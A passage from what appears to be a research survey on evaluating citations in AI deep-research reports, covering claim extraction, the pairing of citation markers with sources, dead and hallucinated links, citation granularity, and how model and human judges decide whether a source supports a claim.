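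*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, uses a model judge to apply this test. For citation recall, the judge gives 0 to an uncited factual claim that needs a source and 1 to a transition, summary or reasoning step. *DEER* exempts common knowledge, subjective claims and the author's own findings. *ReportBench* (2025) leaves opinions, analysis, common knowledge and vague statements out of its list of uncited claims. A prompt in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) also exempts plot descriptions in articles about books or films, presumably because the work itself is the source.

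Some of these exemptions are easy to defend. "The next section turns to costs" makes no claim about the world outside the report, so no document could support it. Pure opinions are similar, although many sentences combine an opinion with a fact. Claimify's guidelines give the example of a sentence that calls John, the CEO of Company X, a notable example of strong leadership. The praise is an opinion, but the claim that John is the CEO still needs checking. An opinion that the text attributes to someone also needs a source, because whether that person holds it is a factual question.

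Deciding whether common knowledge needs support is harder. Requiring support for every statement avoids having to decide what is obvious, but it demands citations that few readers would miss. Exempting common knowledge is a more natural standard, but the result then depends on which claims the judge treats as obvious, and a language model trained on most of the web may label a great many claims that way.

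Summaries and reasoning steps seem the riskiest sentences to exempt in a long report. Under Claimify's guidelines, a sentence that introduces or concludes a list of details usually contains no factual claim of its own. This is reasonable when the sentence only repeats the details, but a conclusion can easily go further than its evidence, for example by turning three cases into "most". The claim that the Halden repairs cost twice as much as the bridge is calculated from two prices. Without its markers, a judge might well exempt it as a reasoning step, although a reader would have good reason to ask where the prices came from.

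Even trained people find it hard to decide whether a sentence contains a verifiable claim. In the Claimify study, three annotators who knew the field labelled sentences for this. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.44 in the first practice round and rose to 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements.

Exemptions can also distort a score. *DEEPRUBRIC* averages a score over all claims and gives exempt statements a perfect score. Suppose a report has ten cited claims, five with perfect scores and five with zero, for an average of 0.5. Adding ten exempt transitional sentences would raise the average to 0.75 without improving any citation. Leaving exempt statements out of the calculation avoids this, though a system could still benefit from writing vaguely enough to be exempt. A report's score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluators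 also state how many statements they exempted and why.

### What splitting loses

Splitting a sentence into claims often loses qualifiers. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The extractor RefChecker splits this into several short claims, one of which is that France has a population of 64.5 million. A source that includes the overseas departments would contradict that claim but not the original sentence. Another extractor, VeriScore, keeps everything in one claim, so a mistake in the year makes the whole claim fail even if the rest is right.

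TriQua is designed to avoid both problems. It stores the population figure as a core claim and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The judge sees them together but can mark each one wrong separately. On 157 generated biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.085 for RefChecker and 0.090 for VeriScore. The improvement is small, and biographies contain fewer complicated claims than most research reports.

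Splitting a sentence can also remove the link between a cause and its effect. Sources may then support each claim separately without supporting the link. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. They argue that it can't be split without losing essential context, because it asserts a connection between the impeachment and the precedent.

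Keeping the connections between parts of a claim makes the claim harder to support. When annotators compared 320 of VeriScore's claims with search results, they found support for only 55%. In some of the inconclusive cases, the results covered the parts of a claim but did not confirm the link between them. Identifying these cases is useful for attribution because a reader would want to know that the link has no source.

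Sometimes, though, splitting exposes an unsupported causal claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a claim that expression of the gene variant APOE4 in neurons increases two processes, "causing" certain neurons to degenerate. The evidence supports the two increases but not the last part. A checker that read the whole claim accepted it, apparently because most of it was right. When given the parts separately, the checker rejected the one about degeneration. But the split also changed the meaning slightly. The original can be read as attributing the degeneration to the two processes, whereas the extracted claim attributes it directly to APOE4 expression.

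Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, have the model list causal, temporal and other relationships before it splits a sentence. Their trained splitter produced an average of 8.14 claims per input, compared with 22.92 for FActScore and 1.66 for a method that splits very little. Verification using these claims reached a macro-F1 (which weights each possible verdict equally) of 71.75%, compared with 69.76% using claims from VeriScore's prompt. Most of this gain seems to come from training, because the method scored 2.58 points lower when used only as a prompt, slightly below VeriScore.

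Some claims leave out too much detail to preserve the original meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence that describes Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller as the architect of controversial immigration policies. An extractor might reduce it to "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a building architect named John Miller would then support the claim, even though it is irrelevant to the original sentence.

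### How claim size and evidence affect verdicts

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, 2025) tested whether smaller claims are easier to judge. They started with atomic claims that people had extracted from generated biographies and repeatedly merged them in pairs to get claims containing 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 facts. They also split some atomic claims into partly trivial ones. They define a claim's "atomicity" as log₂ of the number of facts it contains, so a claim with higher atomicity is less atomic.

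They then gave the claims to three small language models and measured each model's confidence, meaning the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". Confidence correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88). With retrieved evidence, one model's confidence was highest on single facts, another's on pairs and the third's on groups of four. So the best claim size depends on the model that checks the claims, and the smallest size isn't always best.

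Lu and colleagues also trained a component to decide when to stop splitting, using the judge's confidence as the reward. On claims from Perplexity, accuracy rose by 0.12 on average. On claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose, but accuracy barely changed and in some settings fell. For ChatGPT claims containing four facts, for example, accuracy with retrieval was 0.65, compared with 0.84 using FActScore's splitting prompt.

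A stronger judge may do better on a short claim if the claim isn't split at all. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested this on difficult claims that came with the relevant evidence. Their larger model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.2% when it judged each claim whole, 85.9% with TriQua's splitting, 83.6% with VeriScore's and 81.1% with RefChecker's. Splitting made the judge too strict, because one rejected part was enough to reject the whole claim. However, these claims were short, and a verdict on a whole claim doesn't show which part is wrong, so the result supports splitting less finely but not giving a long report a single verdict.

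Splitting may also fail because the judge is given too much evidence with each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex claims from Twitter rumours about five news events into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators marked the passages in news articles that bore on each sub-claim. A language model then judged whether each original claim was true or false. When given the whole claim and all the evidence, it had a macro-F1 of 0.564.

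The table shows the model's scores when it also received the sub-claims. The researchers either repeated all the evidence after every sub-claim or gave each sub-claim only its own passages. They also varied whether the model saw verdicts on the sub-claims, and whether those verdicts came from people or from the same model.

| Verdicts on the sub-claims | All evidence repeated | Matched evidence |
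|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| Model's own verdicts | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |

Splitting a claim into parts helped most when the model had both evidence matched to each part and human verdicts on the parts, scoring 0.0625 higher than with the whole claim. This is close to a best case, since the model had been told which parts were true. With matched evidence but no verdicts, it did worse than with the whole claim. When it relied on its own verdicts, matching the evidence made a large difference, and repeating all the evidence for each part lowered the score well below the whole-claim score. On a larger fact-checking dataset without matched evidence, splitting with repeated evidence and no verdicts reduced the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

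The researchers had people do the matching by hand, which would be expensive for a report with hundreds of claims. A cited report already contains a rough matching, because its citation markers attach particular sources to particular sentences.

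## Pairing each claim with the evidence cited for it

Citation markers match claims to sources only roughly, because a marker such as [1] identifies a source without showing how much of the text depends on it. A marker at the end of a paragraph may cover the last clause, the last sentence or the whole paragraph. Human readers usually guess from context, but a checker needs a rule. That rule determines which source the judge reads for each claim and whether some claims have a source at all.

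### How far a marker reaches

The strictest rule pairs a claim only with the citation markers in its own sentence. This rule is easy to apply and requires no guesswork, but writers and language models rarely repeat a citation in every sentence. In the reports that *DEER* evaluated, only 62.5% of the claims with a citation somewhere in the report had a marker of their own.

Under the same-sentence rule, a claim has no source if its sentence contains no citation. According to *DEER*'s comparison, ResearcherBench counts such claims as ungrounded, DeepResearch Bench ignores them, and ReportBench searches the web for evidence. A web search may show that a claim is true, but not that the report gave a source for it.

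A looser rule lets a citation also cover the uncited sentences before it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) defined a precise version of this rule in *Verifiable by Construction*, where they had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. In their version, a citation covers the k sentences immediately before it, but never reaches back past the previous citation. Sentences that make no claim don't count towards k.

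The choice of k hardly mattered for most of the models, because they cited something after nearly every sentence. But for GPT-4.1-mini, raising k from 1 to 5 increased the share of claims with a citation from 49.6% to 86.3%. This model tended to leave its citations to the end, and one of its answers finishes with five markers in a row. A larger k gives more of that answer's claims a citation, but the reader still has to work out which quotation belongs to which claim.

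Writers may also cite a source once and then keep discussing it without citing it again. To allow for this, *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts any source cited up to w sentences before or after the claim. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, instead prompts the judge to assume that consecutive sentences can share citations, without setting a fixed window.

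A window goes by distance, so it can bring in an irrelevant source and miss a relevant one from an earlier section. *DEER* instead has a model decide which citations belong to a claim. For each sentence s, the model finds the set R(s) of earlier sentences that s depends on for its meaning. If C(s) is the set of citations in s itself, the candidates for checking s are

V(s) = C(s) ∪ ⋃ C(r), for all r in R(s).

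In the paper's example, a report cites a source for the claim that a type of solar cell has exceeded 45% efficiency. The next sentence says that layering materials led to the increase, and the next paragraph says that solar farms will need less land. The citation carries over to both. Another claim, that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, is unrelated to efficiency, so it gets no source.

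This method raises the share of claims that can be checked from 62.5% to about 91%. On 131 claims without markers, the model's citations overlapped with the experts' by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Windows of 5 to 15 sentences captured up to 93% of the right citations but also many wrong ones. The test left out claims that the model had misclassified at an earlier stage, so the model probably performs somewhat worse on a whole report.

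*DEER* argues that a wrongly inherited citation does little harm, because the judge still has to find support in the source. This seems right when the source is irrelevant. But if the source happens to support the claim, the report gets credit for a connection that its readers may never notice. And if the model misses the right citation, the judge never receives the evidence.

The most lenient rule checks every claim against all the sources that the answer cites. This avoids pairing errors and can show whether the evidence exists at all. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* similarly starts by looking for support anywhere in the material an agent received, then tests the citations. That order helps to distinguish an invented claim from one with the wrong citation. Used alone, the all-sources rule would pass a wrong citation as long as another source in the list supported the claim. It also relies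 on readers being willing to search every source, which is unrealistic for a report with a hundred of them.

The four rules give these pairs for the Halden passage:

| Claim | Same sentence | Uncited sentences before the marker | Model decides | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931 | None | Source 1 | None | Sources 1 and 2 |
| 4,000 vehicles a day by 1960 | Source 1 | Source 1 | Source 1 | Sources 1 and 2 |
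| Closed for repairs in 1962 | Source 1 | Source 1 | Source 1 | Sources 1 and 2 |
| Repairs cost twice as much as the bridge | Sources 1 and 2 | Sources 1 and 2 | Sources 1 and 2 | Sources 1 and 2 |
| Most important crossing | None | None | None | Sources 1 and 2 |

The second column of pairs assumes that k is at least 2, since with k = 1 the marker would not reach the opening sentence. The model-based column follows *DEER*'s formula, which uses only earlier sentences and so finds no source for the first sentence of a text. But *DEER*'s instructions for human annotators allow sentences to share a citation at the end of a paragraph, which would assign Source 1 to the opening year. The last claim is also debatable. A model might treat "it" as a link to the earlier sentences, so that the claim inherits their citations, but the hurricane example suggests that sharing a subject isn't enough.

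The most awkward case is the closure, which only Source 2 reports, although the sentence cites only Source 1. The judge can catch this citation error under three of the rules, but not under the all-sources rule, which also pairs the claim with Source 2.

### Judging several sources together or separately

When a claim has several citations, the judge can read them together or one at a time. In the Halden cost comparison, Source 1 gives the price of the bridge as £40,000 and Source 2 gives the cost of the repairs as £80,000. Together they support "twice as much", provided the judge accepts that they are about the same bridge. A judge who reads them one at a time will find that neither supports the comparison, because each gives only one of the two costs.

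Giving each pair of claim and source its own verdict, as *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* does, penalises claims that need several sources together. For example, a cost comparison that combines figures from separate sources can never be rated fully supported, even if its citations are exactly right. This is a serious drawback for deep research reports, which people use largely to combine information from many documents.

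Joint checking, by contrast, can miss useless citations. If the Halden passage also cited a page about an unrelated bridge for the cost comparison, the joint verdict would be the same. Some evaluations therefore address two questions. Patel and colleagues ask whether all the cited sources together support everything in a sentence, and whether each source supports at least one claim in it. Both Halden sources should pass a test of whether each source helps, since each supplies one of the two prices. Citation recall and citation precision build on these two questions.

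Grouping claims by source saves money because the judge can check many claims against a page in one pass. When *DEER*'s judge checked claims in groups of 20 that shared a web address, the cost per thousand claims fell from $12.84 to $3.46, and accuracy, measured by F1, rose from 87.3% to 91.6%. But a claim that draws on two pages then needs an extra step to combine the evidence.

### Obtaining the text of the source

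A checker has to open the cited link before judging whether the source supports the claim. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links that ten commercial systems (eight models with web search and two deep research agents) had given in response to 100 research queries. If a page failed to load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

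Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed to load, and 3.0% to 13.3% also had no archived copy. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Links tested | Failed to load | No archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
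| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Rao and colleagues pooled the links from each type of system and found a hallucination rate of 10.7% for the two deep research agents and 4.8% for the search models. They suggest that an agent working in many steps may blend the addresses of several pages into one that never existed. But the gap comes entirely from Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models. So the study doesn't show that deep research agents in general invent more links, and newer systems may behave differently.

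The archive test can also be wrong, because it counts a real page as hallucinated if the archive never saved it. The true rates of hallucinated links could therefore be lower than the ones Rao and colleagues report, although they describe theirs as lower bounds.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. In one experiment, three models with web search used a tool that tests links to correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

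A checker can't always read a page that exists. The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of the links in the corrected answers, mostly because of paywalls, time-outs and sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers used a real browser to open a sample of 600 such links from an earlier run, 32% loaded normally, 57% led to working sites that blocked access, and 11% were dead. Many of the blocked pages belonged to academic publishers, so a checker may have the most trouble reading the sources that experts most want cited.

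How evaluators treat unreadable pages can matter more than how they treat unsupported claims. When two people checked 100 claims for *DEER*, they found 82 supported and 5 unsupported. The other 13 presumably received the remaining label, "Error", which covers dead links, paywalls and processing failures. The support rate would then be 94% among readable cases, or 82% if every error counts as a failure. Keeping errors as a separate category seems best, because a paywall is not evidence against a claim. When only a paper's title is available, the judge in *AstaBench* accepts the citation if the title suggests that the paper is likely to be relevant, even though a relevant paper may well contradict the claim.

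Pages also change. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which over 70% of the links in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer led to the cited material. A link test would pass any of these pages that still loaded. The judge might then reject a claim that the old version supported, or accept one that it didn't. Saving a copy of each page when the system reads it would avoid this problem.

Even when the page is available, the judge may see only part of it. *DEER* cuts long documents into chunks of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and shows the judge only the two that seem most relevant to the claim. If the supporting sentence is in another chunk, the claim will look unsupported to the judge. Showing only two chunks reduced the cost per thousand claims from $3.46 to $0.95, but F1 fell from 91.6% to 87.3%.

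Converting a page to plain text can also introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o transcribe the figures and tables in their medical guidelines. If it misread a dose in a table, the judge would compare the claim with the wrong dose.

### Page, paragraph or sentence

A citation's granularity is how much text it points to, such as a whole page, a paragraph or a single sentence. Citing a whole page gives readers all the context but leaves them to find the relevant part, while a single sentence is quick to check but may not make sense alone. For example, someone who sees only the second sentence of Source 1, "By 1960 some 4,000 vehicles crossed it each day," can't tell which bridge it describes.

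In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the size of the cited chunks affects citation quality. They divided documents into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters answered questions about the documents and cited chunks by number. The models always received the whole document, so only the divisions changed. Because larger chunks contain more text, the researchers compared only statements that cited a similar total number of sentences.

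In one example, a model correctly answers a question about Alberic III but cites only the sentence that names him. The fact about his relationship to someone else depends on the neighbouring sentences, so the citation doesn't support the answer. When the same sentences form one chunk, a single citation covers both his name and the relationship.

Citation scores usually peaked with chunks of 4 to 8 sentences. When the 70-billion-parameter model cited 8 to 15 sentences for a statement, its citation F1 was 0.37 with single-sentence chunks and 0.67 with eight-sentence chunks. Chunk size hardly affected the accuracy of its answers.

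These scores probably exaggerate the advantage of larger chunks. F1 here combines whether the cited chunks together support the statement with the share of those chunks that contain anything relevant. A chunk of eight sentences counts as relevant even if only one of them is, but if the eight were cited separately, the other seven would count as errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that a model able to pick out the right sentence would have cited only that one.

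The Alberic problem is real, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement in F1. If short chunks failed mainly because they separate subjects from facts, the shortest chunks should also score worst on support from all the cited chunks taken together. But for statements citing 4 to 15 sentences, this score was highest with chunks of one or two sentences in seven of eight comparisons. Larger chunks scored higher mainly when the models cited more text.

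The medical study shows more directly that short extracts can leave out what a claim needs. Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. One claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, and its quotation gave the dose but not the week. Zhang and colleagues then had a judge look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that the model had read, which raised the share of supported claims to 85.1%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the cited evidence is the quotation or the section.

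An extract can also give a false impression of its source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* tests for this by checking whether the full document supports the extract as read on its own. In two deep research systems, 3.8% and 6.4% of the sampled extracts failed this test.

People also seem to prefer passages of middle length. Wang and colleagues labelled 200 statements themselves and found that four to eight sentences worked best. One or two often lacked necessary context, and 16 or more were tiring to read. A system could also highlight the key sentence and show the paragraph around it, so that readers can tell what a pronoun like "it" refers to.

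## Judging whether a source supports a claim

After a checker pairs a claim with its evidence, a judge decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The judge receives the text of both and returns a label such as "supported" or "not supported".

In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the user's question and the full answer as well as the claim and its source. The additions didn't improve its verdicts and sometimes made them worse. With the question included, the model could confuse support with usefulness and reject a claim that its source supported because the source didn't quite answer the question. But the rest of the answer can be left out safely only if an earlier step has replaced every pronoun in the claim with what it refers to.

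### Entailment models, language models and people

An entailment model learns from pairs of texts to predict whether the second follows from the first. To check whether a source supports a claim, a checker gives the model the source as the first text and the claim as the second. The best-known model used this way is named after *TRUE* (2022), which compared measures of factual consistency on a standard collection of texts that people had labelled. Earlier comparisons had looked mainly at whether a measure ranked whole systems in the same order as people did, which left unclear how often it was right about a single example.

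T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, was one of the strongest performers after further training on ANLI, a set of entailment problems. *TrueTeacher* (2023) evaluates such models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random consistent example gets a higher score than a random inconsistent one. ROC-AUC doesn't require a cut-off score, but anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict on each claim has to choose one.

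A general language model can do the same job with a rubric in its prompt. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o this way in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. TREC is an annual evaluation of search systems, backed by the US standards institute NIST. In the prompt, they warned the model that fluent answers may contain slight inaccuracies and suggested putting "according to the citation" before the statement. The model had to answer "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support" without an explanation. The judge in *InsightRAG* (2026) is given the full text of the cited paper and must also name the strongest passage and its page, which makes its verdicts much easier for a person to check.

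Stricter wording in a rubric may only replace one kind of error with another. When Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check every factual detail, the instruction mainly changed the balance between wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims. Worked examples seem to help more. When Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) added nine to the prompt in *Verifying the Verifiers*, GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose from 83.3% to 87.3%.

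Researchers usually measure both kinds of model against human judges, who are expensive. In the search-engine study by Liu, Zhang and Liang, an annotator cost about $15 an hour and gave about 15 verdicts in that time. At that rate, checking a report with 200 claims would take one person over 13 hours and cost about $200.

### Two labels, three or five

Entailment models and the AIS definition use two labels, so partial support counts as failure. This works for checking whether every claim in a text is supported, but it gives a claim with one wrong detail the same label as one that is entirely made up.

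Many evaluations use three labels, though not always the same three. TREC's labels record how much of a statement the source supports. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) uses "attributable", "extrapolatory" and "contradictory", which distinguish a source with too little information to judge the claim from one that conflicts with it.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives an example of a source that contradicts the claim it is cited for. The claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cites a calculus textbook, which defines it as an infinite sum. At TREC, this claim would have to be labeled "No Support", although TREC defines that label as "completely irrelevant" and the textbook isn't. A contradiction is also more serious for the reader than an irrelevant citation, because it suggests that the claim is false.

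*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi et al., 2025) rates all of a statement's citations together on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 means the citations fully support the statement and none is missing or unnecessary. A 4 allows one slightly unnecessary citation or one missing citation that is potentially relevant, and a 1 means the statement has no support or only misleading citations. Because a fully supported statement can lose a point for an unnecessary citation, the scale measures more than support.

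| Scheme | Labels | If the source supports only part of the claim | If the source contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS, entailment models | Two | Not supported | Not supported |
| TREC | Full, partial, none | Partial | None, as the nearest fit |
| *InsightRAG* | Full, partial, unsupported | Partial | Unsupported |
| *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* | Attributable, extrapolatory, contradictory | Extrapolatory, as the nearest fit | Contradictory |
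| *CiteEval* | 1 to 5 | Below 5 | Low, as a misleading citation |

Evaluations also differ in how they count partial support, so a support rate means little unless the evaluators say which way they counted it. *InsightRAG* counts both full and partial support as "supported" in its reported rate. Its rubric labels claims that overstate their source as partially supported, so the rate can include exaggerated claims. In the benchmark that *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines, partial support counts towards citation precision but not citation recall.

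### Two claims from the Halden passage

The passage cites Source 1 for the claim that the Halden bridge closed for repairs in 1962. Source 1 gives the bridge's construction cost, its opening year and its traffic in 1960. It doesn't mention a closure, any repairs or the year 1962, so the right label is "no support". Source 1 doesn't contradict the claim either, since a bridge that was busy in 1960 could still close two years later.

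A judge could easily be too generous here. Someone who has also read Source 2 knows that the closure happened and may let that decide the verdict. Others might choose partial support because the claim and the source are about the same bridge, but a shared subject doesn't support anything the claim asserts.

The verdict also depends on whether judges rate whole sentences or individual claims. The original sentence also contains the traffic figure, which Source 1 does support, so TREC's judges, who rate whole sentences, would give it partial support. Judges who rated its two claims separately would find full support for the traffic figure and none for the other claim.

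The other claim, that the 1962 repairs cost twice as much as the bridge itself, needs both sources. The judge has to accept that they are about the same bridge and read "the bridge itself" as the cost of building it. The judge then only has to divide £80,000 by £40,000, which gives 2.

Full support seems right, because people normally compare the sums paid unless they mention inflation. A strict judge might still object that a pound bought less in 1962 than in 1931, so the repairs cost less than twice as much in real terms. The support is joint, so a judge who saw only Source 1 could give partial support at most. This would happen at TREC, where judges read only the first passage cited for each sentence because the budget doesn't cover reading them all.

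### Harder cases

Judges can disagree about a claim even when checking it takes only simple arithmetic. One claim in *AttributionBench* is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The evidence places Ireland's last appearance in the finals "24 years earlier" than the 2026 tournament. The human annotators accepted the claim, but GPT-3.5 arrived at 1994 and rejected it. Li and colleagues list the case as a doubtful label because they think the extract can't establish the claim. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the annotators seem to have been right. Rounding is less clear-cut, because whether a source that gives 1000.3 supports a claim that gives 1000 depends on how much precision the context requires.

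When the evidence is spread over several passages, the judge has to find and combine all of it. Small models are weaker at this. Seo and colleagues tested MiniCheck, a specialised model with 7 billion parameters, and found that it performed about as well as much larger models on summaries and ordinary answers. On CoverBench, a set of claims that require complex reasoning, its macro-F1 was about 60%, at least 15 points below OpenAI's o1. Training can narrow the gap. When they added 25,200 synthetic multi-step examples to the training data of a similar model, its CoverBench score rose from 58.5% to 66.0%.

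Dropped qualifiers are a particular danger in law, where a rule may apply only under certain conditions. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Chinese legal research reports and checks separately whether a report describes a legal source faithfully and whether the source supports the claim it is cited for. A report can fail the first check by leaving out a limiting condition. It can fail the second by describing the rule accurately but drawing a broader conclusion than the rule allows. A strict entailment test should catch both errors, but it will miss the second if the extractor gives the judge only the description of the rule and not the conclusion.

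A claim may also report a cause where the source gives only two facts side by side. In one TREC example, an answer about Taylor Swift says that her relationship with John Mayer was reportedly strained by their age difference and his reputation as a playboy. The quoted passage mentions the 11-year gap and the reputation, but not that either caused any strain. Both the human judge and GPT-4o chose partial support, which is reasonable, but the unsupported causal link is the main point of the sentence. Similarly, if a report says that one thing causes another and cites a study that found only a correlation, the study supports just the association.

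Judges also differ in their background knowledge. Seo and colleagues discuss a football report in which the claim and the document appear to refer to the same club by different names, "Red Devils" and "United". A judge who doesn't know that both are names for Manchester United may reject the claim. In *AttributionBench*, annotators rejected the claim that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars* because the evidence gave only the surname "Pickler". GPT-3.5 accepted the claim, as most readers probably would, but the annotators followed the stricter rule.

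Finally, a source may contradict itself. Suppose an article gives 1931 as the bridge's opening year in the text and 1932 in a photo caption. In Kaufmann and Kaufmann's analysis, a source supports whatever is true in every situation that fits its content. No situation fits both dates, so by this analysis the article would support every claim, which is absurd. If one date clearly corrects the other, a judge can use the corrected date. Otherwise it seems best to report both passages and leave the claim unresolved, but none of the labels above covers this case.

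### How well judges do

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues) was an early attempt to compare automatic judges fairly. It combined seven datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 of about 80% after fine-tuning on the task. Without fine-tuning on the task, the T5 entailment model from *TRUE* did about as well as GPT-4, the leading general model of the time, despite being much smaller. T5 scored 72.2% on four of the datasets and 80.5% on the other three, while GPT-4 scored 73.3% and 78.9% when it reasoned before answering.

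These models are out of date, but their errors are still instructive. The researchers examined 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes and attributed 66% of them to missed or misread details. In one, the model judged that the source supported a claim that a man had become a traitor to his party, when the source said only that he seemed to have fallen out of favour with the regime. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had seen the whole web page and the model was given only an extract, so it isn't always clear that the model was wrong in those cases.

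The TREC 2024 study is much larger. NIST's judges rated sentences from 45 submissions on 36 topics, and GPT-4o rated the same sentences. On 22 topics, the NIST judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. On the other 14, they saw its labels and could change them. The table shows how often each judge used each label.

| Condition | Judge | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch (6,742 pairs) | People | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
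| From scratch (6,742 pairs) | GPT-4o | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |
| Editing the model's label (4,165 pairs) | People | 43.5% | 25.8% | 30.7% |
| Editing the model's label (4,165 pairs) | GPT-4o | 49.1% | 31.9% | 19.0% |

When people worked from scratch, they and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. This isn't much, since two judges assigning labels at random with the same frequencies would agree about 34% of the time. The largest disagreement was over irrelevant or nearly irrelevant passages. In 15.1% of cases, GPT-4o chose partial support and the person chose none. When people edited GPT-4o's labels instead, agreement rose to 72%.

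Human judges made many of the mistakes behind their disagreements with GPT-4o, so the disagreements don't establish that GPT-4o was too lenient. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disagreements without relying on the earlier labels. In the first condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge only 31% of the time. In the second, the figures were 52% and 37%. Because these results come from one person and include only disputed cases, they don't measure overall accuracy, but they do show that a human label can't be assumed correct.

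GPT-4o and the human judges also made different mistakes. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. It also chose "partial support" when a passage merely had a similar theme. The human judges overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One chose "no support" for the claim that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage included it. Human judges also occasionally chose "full support" for a sentence that the passage didn't back at all, and the researchers suspect these judges were relying on memory.

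A second model may not provide an independent check. Llama 3.1 405B also judged the disputed cases, and it agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the human judges. Both models labelled about half of these cases as partial support. They may have been right, or they may share a tendency to choose that label.

TREC 2025 used longer, more complex questions and a newer judge, GPT-OSS 120B. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) again gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one without a citation. Dividing its 1.5 points by its two citations gives a weighted precision of 0.75, and dividing them by its three sentences gives a weighted recall of 0.5.

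On the 17 questions that NIST's judges assessed for support, the model ranked the systems in much the same order as the judges did but gave nearly all of them higher scores. The top system's weighted recall was 0.84 when the judges assessed support and 0.95 when the model did. The gap varied a lot between systems. Another system scored 0.48 with the judges and 0.79 with the model, which moved it from 17th place to sixth. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to which systems are better, but a less reliable guide to how much of an answer is supported.

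Better models may not close the gap entirely, because some of the labels used to test them are wrong or debatable. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and had four language models judge them. They then inspected by hand the 344 examples in which a model disagreed with the benchmark's label and three further model judges found its reasoning sound. They found that 159 were ambiguous, 117 had the wrong label, and only 68 were clear errors by the model.

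About 16% of the collection was ambiguous or mislabelled. The researchers warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks because they had already filtered out many unclear statements and didn't inspect every remaining example. Of the ambiguous cases, 38% were mainly due to incomplete or indirect information in the document, 30% to unclear language, 20% to background knowledge and 10% to numerical precision.

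Cleaning up the labels changed the rankings. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine models, and o1 rose from third to second. The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the clean examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. A judge's errors on clear cases are a reason to look for a better judge, but for ambiguous cases, rewriting the claim may be more useful.

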